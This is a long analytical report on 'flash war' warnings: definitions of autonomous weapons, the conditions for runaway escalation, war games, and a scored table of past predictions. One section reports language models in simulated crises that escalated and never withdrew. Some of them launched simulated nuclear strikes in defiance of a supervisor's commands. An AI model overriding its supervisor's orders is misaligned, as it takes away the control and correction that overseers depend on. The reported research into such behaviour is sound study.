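# Flash War Warnings and the Autonomy Actually Fielded in Weapons

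## What a flash war is and what counts as an autonomous weapon

A flash war is fighting that starts or escalates because opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. Since the early 2010s, campaigners and defence analysts have warned that something similar could happen with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

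Most of the weapons that armed forces have fielded have more limited autonomy. Warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles while a crew watches. Some drones home in on a vehicle that a pilot has marked on a screen, while others have no such software and a person flies them all the way. Reports of drones that choose their own targets go back at least to 2021, when a UN Security Council report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. The maker disputes that description of the Kargu-2, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026. More such reports have appeared since 2025, but the evidence for them is uneven.

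Sceptics think flash war is unlikely, either because armed forces won't delegate enough to machines or because delegation wouldn't cause runaway escalation, and they count more than a decade without one as evidence. For those who accept the warning, the same years may only mean that the technology is immature. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) repeats the warning that autonomous systems can cause unintended escalation and accidental conflict. Governments will have to act on one view or the other fairly soon. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have discussed these weapons since 2013, has a review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. According to *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (Outlook India, 2026), states agreed on the basic elements of a definition only in September.

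### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 that afternoon the American stock market began to fall steeply. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, reacted to price moves that other programs had helped to cause, and their selling set off more selling. The market lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, traded for a penny, while others were priced at $100,000. These figures come from *Flash War*, an undated blog post in which Lewis blames the programs outright. The analogy needs only the weaker claim that automated selling moved faster than the people who might have stopped it. An automatic switch then halted trading for five seconds and the market reset, according to one reader's notes on Scharre's *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons. A regulator later cancelled tens of thousands of trades.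 Individual stocks now have their own circuit breakers, which trip daily. They suspend trading when a price moves too far too quickly, so the programs have no new price moves to react to and people have time to examine what is happening.

Paul Scharre, the book's author, is a former US Army Ranger who worked at the Pentagon and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he asks whether armed forces could stumble into a flash war, in which fast interactions "escalate in ways that humans really struggle to control". He says competition might lead them there, because whoever reacts faster has an advantage and the other side then has to speed up. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) describes Chinese military academics speculating about a "battlefield singularity", when combat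 moves too quickly for human decisions.

The notes on Scharre's book list two commercial accidents besides the flash crash. In 2012 a faulty algorithm lost one trading firm $460 million in 45 minutes, a malfunction that better testing might have caught. In the other case, two algorithms drove the price of a book to $23 million because each had a rule for responding to the other, which can happen even when neither program is faulty. A flash war, like the flash crash, would arise from this kind of interaction. A defensive gun that shoots down a friendly aircraft has malfunctioned, but it hasn't started a flash war unless another machine fires back. Flash wars are hard to prevent because an armed force can test its own weapons but can't test them against the enemy's actual software.

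How well the analogy applies to weapons is debatable. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania argues that war is the worse case because trading algorithms work under structured constraints, whereas military systems will meet adversaries in unstructured, high-pressure settings. It reasons that if a crash can happen in a tightly regulated market, a flash war could erupt even faster. The contrast between the settings seems right, but the conclusion about speed doesn't follow from it. Looser rules make the machines harder to predict without making a drone fly faster. According to the notes on *Army of None*, physical weapons act on a timescale closer to that of humans. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres, which is long enough for someone to make a telephone call.

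### The chain of conditions

A flash war needs all of the following at once.

1. **Automated weapons on both sides.** If autonomous drones attack soldiers who have only rifles, the result may be terrible, but no second machine answers the first and there is no loop to run away.
2. **Contact between them.** The weapons have to be within reach of each other's sensors and fire. Two automatic guns in different oceans can't interact.
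3. **Authority to fire without asking.** Technical ability is not enough. Some commander must have switched on the automatic mode and allowed it for the kind of target the other side presents.
4. **Reactions too fast for a person to stop.** With software this is easy to satisfy. With drones and missiles it depends on how long they take to arrive, whether anyone notices, and whether a radio link still exists to call them off. Minutes can be too short. Hehir describes a US Navy test in which a drone boat escaped human control for only three minutes and capsized a tugboat (an accident with one machine and no opponent, so it bears on this condition and on no other).
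5. **Effects large enough to widen the conflict.** Two unmanned aircraft might destroy each other in a second, and both governments might decide to let it pass. For the conflict to widen, the losses have to draw in more weapons or push leaders to retaliate.
6. **No mechanism that halts the exchange.** A stock exchange can suspend every trader's programs together. Between enemies nobody has that power, and each side can only restrain its own weapons.

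US military policy includes some restraint of that one-sided kind. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to complete their engagements within the time and area that commanders intend. A weapon that can't do so must break off or get further input from an operator. This would stop an exchange if the opponent's weapons fire only in response, but it would do little against weapons that keep attacking regardless.

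The chain seems to favour sceptics, because one link that reliably fails is enough to prevent a flash war. But multiplying the probabilities of the links would understate the risk, because the links are not independent. The same pressure for speed that leads both sides to buy automated weapons also leads them to grant authority in advance and to shorten reaction times. Six links with an even chance each would therefore all hold more often than the one time in 64 expected if they were independent.

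The first three conditions also help us judge how much the absence of flash wars counts as evidence against the warnings. *Exposure* is the time that opposing weapons, supervised or unsupervised, have spent in contact while authorized to fire on each other. If exposure has been close to zero, both the sceptics and the people who issued the warnings would expect no flash war so far.

### Three ways of dividing control

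Weapons differ in who picks the target and in whether anyone can stop the attack afterwards.

A *human-directed* weapon attacks only what a person has chosen, even if it flies itself to the target. Many drones with terminal guidance work this way: a person marks the target, and onboard software steers the drone through the last part of its flight. Just Security gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a one-way attack drone that can circle an area before it strikes). Operators flew it until the final dive, and the software could keep pursuing the chosen target if the link dropped.

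A *human-supervised* weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode is one example. Adaptive cruise control is similar, since the car brakes and accelerates on its own and the driver can take over at any moment.

An *unsupervised* weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody able to stop it. A mousetrap left in a cellar overnight is a household example, and the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, is an early military one. "Selecting" a target can be simple, as the mousetrap shows. According to Outlook India, citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, an autonomous weapon uses sensors to detect characteristics such as heat, shape or speed and compares them with a stored target profile. The Red Cross definition is otherwise very similar to the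 American one.

Military writers often call the three arrangements human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. Outlook India notes that these are not universally agreed legal classifications. They also describe how people use a weapon at least as much as how engineers built it. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A change of orders, and perhaps of settings, could move the same drone from "in the loop" to "out of the loop" without any difference visible to an outside observer. Similarly, a person who has a stop button but only two seconds to use it is formally a supervisor, but may have no real control over the weapon.

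### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The next sentence of the directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes operator-supervised systems, so a weapon counts as autonomous even when someone is standing by to override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target, regardless of how the weapon travels.

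Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version of the directive replaces the 2012 term "human operator" with "operator". The change is less alarming than it sounds, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the United States has deliberately left "appropriate" vague. Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. One exception, which covers the ship's gun, is for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks and that fire at objects,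 not people. The Pentagon therefore regards such guns as autonomous weapons, but familiar enough to go through ordinary procurement.

The directive does not apply to mines, which closely resemble the mousetrap, or to autonomous cyber capabilities, where reactions are fastest and the stock market analogy probably fits best.

This text may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update, which was due within 90 days according to Just Security. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reported that the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September.

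### How the definition sets the size of the gap

Just Security complains that people use these terms interchangeably for any weapon that operates without constant human control. Three familiar weapons get different classifications under this loose usage, the directive's definition, and the narrow sense that campaigners' phrases like "killer robot" tend to suggest.

| Weapon | Loose usage: no constant human control | Directive 3000.09: selects its own targets | Narrow usage: nobody can stop it |
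|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a target a person chose | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that hunts alone | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

On the loose usage, there is hardly any gap between the autonomy in the warnings and the autonomy in fielded weapons, because armed forces have fired homing missiles for decades. Sceptics could then point to a very long record of autonomy without a flash war, but that record would be weak evidence, because a missile that goes where a person sent it meets almost none of the conditions in the chain. On the narrow usage, the gap is wide, though the Harpy and the weapons in some contested recent reports would count as autonomous. The directive's definition is more useful. It implies that autonomous weapons have been in service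 for a long time, and it leaves open why they have been mostly defensive and mostly supervised, and whether that is changing.

Official statements need the same care. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But automatic guns on American warships do select and strike targets, in the directive's terms. The official's statement can still be true if "AI technologies" excludes older automation that follows fixed rules, as the official presumably intended, but it would be false as a description of the whole American arsenal.

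Even the directive's distinction is hard to apply in some cases. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that an operator selected. A real case, a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, raises much the same difficulty. Outlook India, drawing on a New York Times investigation, describes operators who directed a drone towards the station and software that then picked the object to hit, apparently some propane tanks. If the investigators have interpreted the wreckage correctly, the drone was an autonomous weapon, though its operators chose the place it would strike.

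For these reasons, this report follows the directive and uses "autonomous weapon" for both supervised and unsupervised systems, specifying the control arrangement wherever it matters. The evidence on the gap starts with the theory and war games behind the warnings and the record of the predictions themselves. The report then covers weapons inventories, the service history of defensive systems, battlefield reports, procurement and official rules, and the software that helps people find targets. It also draws a comparison from another field, the older warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor."

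## The theory and the war games behind the warnings

The main sources for the flash war warning are Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) and Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019). Two claims in this literature are often treated as one. The *delegation claim* is that competition in speed will push armed forces into letting machines attack without human approval. The *interaction claim* is that opposing machines with that authority will react to each other in ways that neither side foresaw.

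A flash war requires both the delegation claim and the interaction claim to be true, but either could be true without the other. Armed forces might delegate widely and find that the machines on both sides behave much as their designers expected. Or the interactions might be so unstable that commanders refuse to delegate. Altmann and Sauer mention that autonomous weapons could destroy their own side's forces faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces a reason to keep people in the chain of decisions. So the more generals believe the interaction claim, the less likely they are to delegate.

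### Why armed forces might delegate

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a scholar of international relations, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban. They argue that remote control slows a drone down, because it has to send pictures to its pilot and wait for a command. Transmission can take a few seconds, and the wait is much longer if the pilot has to think. A drone that decides on board avoids this delay, so it can shoot first at a remotely controlled opponent. It also keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. Once one side has such drones, the other can't compete with slower ones and has to adopt them too.

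Altmann and Sauer argued that other countries could follow fairly easily, because autonomy depends mainly on software, which people can copy or steal. Much of the hardware comes from civilian industry. The price of lidar, the laser sensor that gives self-driving cars an all-round view, had recently dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars. They thought any country already developing armed drones could achieve some useful degree of autonomy, and they counted ten such countries in 2016, up from two in 2001.

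As evidence that governments see the pressure too, they cite Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense. They present him as saying in March 2016 that the race for speed will inexorably lead to the delegation of lethal authority, but the words they quote are weaker. Work said the United States would delegate only where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He worried that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and said the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" what it would do then.

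In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by delegating decisions to machines whatever the other does, so both delegate even though both would prefer that neither did. Work described a milder competition, in which the United States would rather hold back and would reconsider if a rival didn't. Restraint can then last as long as each side believes the other is holding back, but there is little to base that belief on. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a checkbox on a screen, and that a government could change the software back minutes after an inspection.

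The best support for the delegation claim comes from defence, where delegation has already happened. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) gives the example of an armoured vehicle whose onboard system detects a rocket-propelled grenade, tracks it and fires a countermeasure before the crew knows about it. *Flash Wars*, from the European think tank ECFR, argues more generally that nobody could order each defensive interception in time. A crew that refuses to delegate loses the vehicle because the grenade arrives before they can respond, but an attacker can usually choose when to strike. Attackers come under the same time pressure only if their opponents already have very fast weapons, and the delegation claim is partly meant to establish that opponents will field them. Applying the defensive evidence to attacking swarms is therefore an extrapolation, though not an unreasonable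 one.

Horowitz's article examines how the higher operational speed of autonomous weapons and reduced human control over them affect arms races and the stability of deterrence, according to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that he said at an event that a side fighting at machine speed can win a conflict sooner but can also lose it sooner.

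Fear of losing a war quickly could be dangerous even if no two machines interact and the enemy's weapons are slower than leaders imagine. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a government that expects a conventional war to move too fast for careful decisions about nuclear weapons. It might plan to launch them on warning of an attack, before any enemy warhead lands, or authorize subordinates in advance to launch them.

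Horowitz expects the danger to depend mainly on whether a country trusts its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country that does has little reason to gamble on automation. He also sets out the opposite case, that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation. The danger may not rise steadily as the technology improves. Users tend to trust a new system too much at first and stop looking for its errors, then may trust it too little after some disappointments. If that is right, immature technology isn't necessarily safe, because commanders are most likely to give a weapon authority it can't handle during a period of hype.

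### How opposing machines might interact

Altmann and Sauer's central scenario is a severe political crisis in which two countries have placed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Neither government has decided to fight, but each swarm's software has to respond to signs of an attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm then fires, perhaps because its software mistakes sunlight for a rocket flame, misreads a sudden manoeuvre by the other swarm as an attack, or malfunctions. The other side's software now detects a real attack, and the exchange can escalate without any further error.

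Such a loop needs weapons that shoot back at the attacker. A gun that only shoots down incoming shells stops once it has hit them, but one that also shoots at the launcher keeps the exchange going. Altmann and Sauer noted in 2017 that some advanced defensive systems already targeted the source of incoming fire. They classed these systems as "automatic" rather than autonomous, but admitted that the boundary was blurred.

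Engineers can't find the problem beforehand without the enemy's software. Scharre thinks victory in swarm combat may depend on having the best algorithms rather than the best drones. If so, the algorithms are among an armed force's most valuable secrets, so engineers won't get the enemy's, and the two programs will run together for the first time in the crisis.

The evidence for runaway interaction comes from commerce. Altmann and Sauer cite the flash crash and a book whose price two sellers' programs drove into the millions. The book is an imperfect analogy for a flash war because its price climbed over weeks, nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. It shows that simple programs can drive each other out of control, but also that a person can stop them when there is time. The flash crash was faster, but circuit breakers stopped it. Scharre points out in a *Foreign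 Policy* article, excerpted on the CNAS website, that battlefields have no circuit breakers.

During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, from causes such as sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape fed into the warning system by accident. Each time, people checked again and held back, which kept the false alarm from escalating. Horowitz recounts the best-known case, in 1983, when the Soviet watch officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an American attack. Altmann and Sauer attribute this record partly to flight times, since bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes.

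Half an hour was enough for Petrov and the others, so the danger in the swarm scenario depends heavily on the swarms being "close to each other". Swarms that start far apart leave some minutes for a telephone call, but there is no time for one if they are within sight of each other. Governments could therefore reduce the risk by keeping such weapons apart. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to limit or rule out contact between autonomous weapons, but doubt that any country owning them would accept the loss of military capability.

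They also accept that the escalation mechanism needs autonomous weapons on both sides. They argue separately that a government may be tempted to strike first because swarms are cheap, risk no pilots and are hard to defend against. Such a war would be deliberate, so it wouldn't count as a flash war however fast the drones were.

The theory is least developed on how a clash between machines would become a war between countries. Altmann and Sauer say that interacting swarms could start such a war, but they don't estimate how likely that is. Their strongest reason for concern is that swarms might threaten nuclear forces or their command systems, so that even a small clash would alarm a government far more than the loss of some drones. Researchers have used war games to try to answer questions like what people would do at that point.

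### War games with human players

In 2020 Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American non-profit research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which draws on a war game about a conventional conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones. The researchers concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to reduce tension.

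The most interesting result is that players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. The argument about speed does not cover this reason to delegate. A player who loosens control in effect threatens the opponent that no one may be able to control the next incident. That threat has some force, but loosening control also makes an incident more likely. Because the opponent can't see the setting, they may miss the threat and still have to face the more autonomous weapon.

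RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game can't support much more than that. A game can reveal a course of events that nobody had thought of, as this one did with the settings, but it can't show whether inadvertent escalation would occur in one crisis out of two or one out of a thousand. Because human players can't move at machine speed, a rule or an umpire also has to determine what the machines do between moves, so the results partly reflect what the designers already believed.

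Another RAND project illustrates this. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game. They changed its rules and combat statistics to represent two types of vehicle, those that were remotely operated or fully autonomous and those that used AI to keep track of what was happening around them. The games then showed how both types would perform in small battles. This is a sensible way to study tactics, but rules written in advance can hardly include an interaction between machines that nobody foresaw.

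The Washington think tank CSIS ran crisis games in early 2023 for players with at least ten years' experience in national security, and varied what they knew about how far a rival power had adopted AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the games as a randomised controlled trial. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in play to the information players received, which they can't do with one game that has no comparison group. The trial still tests how people react to the idea of an enemy's AI, and the AI doesn't have to do anything in the game.

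### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024 researchers have also replaced the players with large language models, the software behind chatbots. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that started most of the discussion, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary countries, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries picked from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tried five models and three starting situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each simulation ten times.

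All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they escalated. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers. Violent and nuclear actions were rarer than peaceful ones, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, but they appeared as outliers in most of the models.

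Those models are now old, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Models differ considerably, however. In a study that Elbaum and Panter also summarise, Jensen and colleagues compared seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios and found that the small Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

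Elbaum and Panter, at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether an ordinary user could reduce the effect. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. In some versions they varied the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. In others they kept the temperature at the normal 1.0 and added short instructions. They ran each version ten times.

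| Change to the game | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt more than halved the score, so some of the alarm about Rivera's result was about careless prompting. With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell to zero from a baseline of 0.08 per country per simulation. That baseline amounts to only about six nuclear actions across all ten runs, so the drop is encouraging but not conclusive. Scores still rose during the 14 days in every version. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, which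 matters because a country can always avoid escalation by giving in.

The bigger limitation for flash war is that the changes applied to all eight countries. In a real crisis, a government can add a calming instruction to its own software but not to the enemy's. A more useful experiment would restrain only one side and test whether the other behaved better or took advantage.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Full-scale nuclear attack was rare but did happen. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. When both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict sped up, which is roughly the opposite of what deterrence is meant to do. The models sometimes lowered the level of violence, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal.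 Human leaders have sometimes backed down, so the simulation is at best an incomplete copy of them. Payne says the method is useful only when researchers calibrate it against human reasoning.

All of this bears on flash war only indirectly. Each turn in Rivera's game represents a day, which would give a president time to think over every move. The models chose policies from a list, with no sensors or weapons and no deadline measured in seconds. If governments come to rely on such models for advice, the results are a reason to worry about how leaders would decide whether to retaliate after a clash between machines. They provide almost no evidence about whether the clash would occur.

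No study covered here observed two opposing autonomous weapons with authority to fire on each other, and there were mostly none to observe. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons, excluding defensive guns, were "not yet operational". In 2020 RAND urged planners to consider the escalation problem before fielded systems met in conflict. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that uncertainty about where the technology was heading made assessment difficult, and in spring 2026 Horowitz still thought it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. The theory and the games therefore describe systems that were hypothetical or unfielded at the time. They show that flash war is a coherent possibility but provide almost no basis for judging how likely it is.

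## A decade of predictions scored against events

A decade has passed without a flash war. How much that counts against the warnings depends on what people predicted and by when. The best-known texts contain several different predictions, few of them about escalation.

### The scoring rule

Each claim gets one of four results: borne out, wrong, not yet due, or cannot be tested. The evidence needed to bear a claim out depends on its type. One working weapon is enough for a claim of *technical feasibility*. A claim about *deployment* requires armed forces to use the weapon routinely in combat, one about *spread* requires many owners, and one about *escalation* requires an actual flash war.

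A forecast with a date isn't due until that date, or until the last year if the forecaster gave a range, though it can come true earlier. Without a date, a forecast that something will happen can't be proved wrong, because it could still happen later, and a forecast that something won't happen can't be proved right for the same reason. An undated forecast therefore scores "cannot be tested" unless the event has already happened, which confirms the first kind and refutes the second.

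Several of the warnings are conditional, and those whose condition hasn't come about also score "cannot be tested". If someone predicts that the organisers will cancel Saturday's match if it rains, and Saturday is dry, the prediction was neither right nor wrong. Counting such predictions as true, as formal logic commonly does, would reward anyone who attached an unlikely enough condition.

"Accidents will cause a war" is a stronger forecast than "accidents could cause a war", which is compatible with years of peace. Statements of intention don't count as forecasts, because a government can truthfully say it has no plans to build something and still build it within five years.

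### The warnings in their original words

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, published in 2012, was an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its opening summary reports that some military and robotics experts had predicted that such weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". Human Rights Watch added that other experts gave similar dates but thought a weapon as intelligent as a human was much further off, and that many thought such a weapon impossible.

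The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) set a closer date, stating that deployment of autonomous weapons was, "practically if not legally", feasible "within years, not decades". Its example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. It excluded cruise missiles and drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference. According to an early copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that wants a ban, 20,171 people had signed, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers.

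The letter's most famous phrase, that autonomous weapons "will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", is a conditional prediction about their spread. The signatories thought that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" and would end in cheap, mass-produced weapons. They also thought it "only a matter of time" before the weapons reached the black market and terrorists.

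Two years later, founders and heads of AI and robotics companies signed the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). This letter does mention speed. The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons, "once developed", would permit war "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". They added that "we do not have long to act", but gave no date.

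The short film *Slaughterbots* came out that November. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), an announcement from his own research centre, describes the film's subject as swarms of armed micro-drones that carry out assassinations and terrorist attacks. Russell appears near the end, and Common Dreams (2017) quotes him as saying that the film shows the results of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have". Digital Trends has "militarizing" instead of "miniaturizing". The difference matters a little, because militarising is more of a decision than miniaturising, which is an engineering problem. In both versions he claims that the technologies existed in 2017 but does not say how long combining them would take.

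John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, wrote about "hyperwar" in a naval magazine in 2017. The American Security Project quotes their definition, a type of conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. An extract from their writing in the magazine FORCE adds that responses would become nearly instantaneous. Both passages define the term without predicting when such a war would come, which makes it harder to score against events.

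Others soon treated the definition as a forecast. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) called swarms that decide for themselves "the emerging nature of warfare". By August 2018, Allen and Husain themselves wrote of "the age of hyperwar" in the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*. Some years later, Husain described the original idea more modestly, as something developments in AI "could lead to", and wrote that his goal since then had been to encourage organisational change. Hyperwar was therefore partly a pitch for armed forces to prepare, from an author whose company worked in AI. It doesn't belong with the campaigners' warnings, though people often quote them together.

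Scharre's 2018 article, which CNAS excerpts, has the clearest statement about escalation. He argued that if people cede effective control to machines, "accidents could cause conflicts to spiral out of control", but he did not say when this might happen.

### What officials and doubters forecast

The US Department of Defense's predictions should be scored too. In a 2011 planning document quoted by Human Rights Watch, the department wrote that people would keep control over the choice of individual targets in unmanned systems "for the foreseeable future". The phrase sounds like a forecast but sets no date. Campaigners welcomed the assurance at the time but pointed out that it didn't rule out a later change of policy.

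The British equivalent is more informative. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 2/11* (2011), a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, said that the ministry "currently has no intention" of developing weapons that operate without human intervention in the chain of command. That is an intention, so it is not scored, but the note also made a forecast. It said that until someone achieved artificial intelligence, an unmanned aircraft would probably still need a person at key stages of any mission that involved firing weapons, "apart from some niche tasks". It put the consensus date for artificial intelligence at more than five and less than 15 years away, or between 2016 and 2026.

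This forecast would be hard to prove wrong. If a drone chose its own targets tomorrow, a defender of the note could say that the task was a niche one or that artificial intelligence had arrived. The ministry used "artificial intelligence" to mean a machine that could think at least as well as a human, and people still disagree about whether anyone has built one.

Elsewhere the same officials made a bolder prediction than the campaigners. A chart in the note, based on an American scale of autonomy levels, puts "Fully Autonomous Swarms" at about 2025. Human Rights Watch repeated that date as the ministry's estimate but did not mention the footnote warning that the chart uses a different definition of autonomy from the rest of the document. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reported nothing more advanced than Russian tests with groups of two to six drones. *The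 UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, still says that people often refer to swarming as a future capability.

Human Rights Watch also cites a 2010 forecast by the US Air Force's chief scientist that by 2030 humans would be the weakest component in many systems. A 2011 US roadmap for ground robots expected "full-autonomy packages" for their payloads by 2020. A payload might be a gun or a camera, so this forecast is too vague to score. Both forecasts show that some officials expected machines to stop needing human control while their colleagues were promising to keep it.

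In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published on 2 June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones "at scale" and called promises of an immediate revolution premature. It also forecast that such drones were unlikely to replace the mass of small piloted drones "over the coming months".

### Twelve statements and their results

| Who and when | Claim | Type | Deadline | Condition | Result |
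|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Fully autonomous weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years" | Feasibility | 2032–2042 | None | Borne out early if reports from 2024–2025 are accurate; otherwise not yet due |
| Future of Life Institute letter, July 2015 | Deployment feasible "within years, not decades" | Feasibility | 2025 (strict) or 2035 (lenient) | None | Borne out, on similar evidence |
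| Same letter | "The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" | Spread | None | A major power pushes ahead | Cannot be tested |
| Future of Life Institute letter to the UN, August 2017 | War "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend" | Escalation | None | Someone develops the weapons | Cannot be tested |
| Russell in *Slaughterbots*, November 2017 | Micro-drone swarms can come from "technologies that we already have" | Feasibility | None | Someone integrates them | Cannot be tested |
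| Allen and Husain, 2017 | War with people "almost entirely absent" from decisions | Deployment | None | None | Cannot be tested |
| Scharre, September 2018 | Accidents "could cause conflicts to spiral out of control" | Escalation | None | People cede control to machines | Cannot be tested |
| US Department of Defense, 2011 | People will keep choosing individual targets | Deployment | "Foreseeable future" | None | Cannot be tested |
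| UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Armed missions will need human intervention, niche tasks aside | Deployment | None | Nobody has achieved artificial intelligence | Cannot be tested |
| Chart in the same note | Fully autonomous swarms | Feasibility | About 2025 | None | Wrong (too early) |
| US Air Force chief scientist, 2010 | Humans will be the weakest component in many systems | Feasibility | 2030 | None | Not yet due |
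| Institute for the Study of War, June 2025 | AI drones won't replace the mass of piloted ones | Deployment | "The coming months" | None | Borne out |

Cheap drones have become ubiquitous since 2015, but their spread does not fulfil the Kalashnikov prediction, because people fly most of them and the signatories excluded drones for which humans make the targeting decisions. Russell made the same distinction when Crowder (2017) interviewed him about the film. He said his team had called the film's weapons "drones" for want of a better word, although they knew that a drone is a remotely piloted vehicle.

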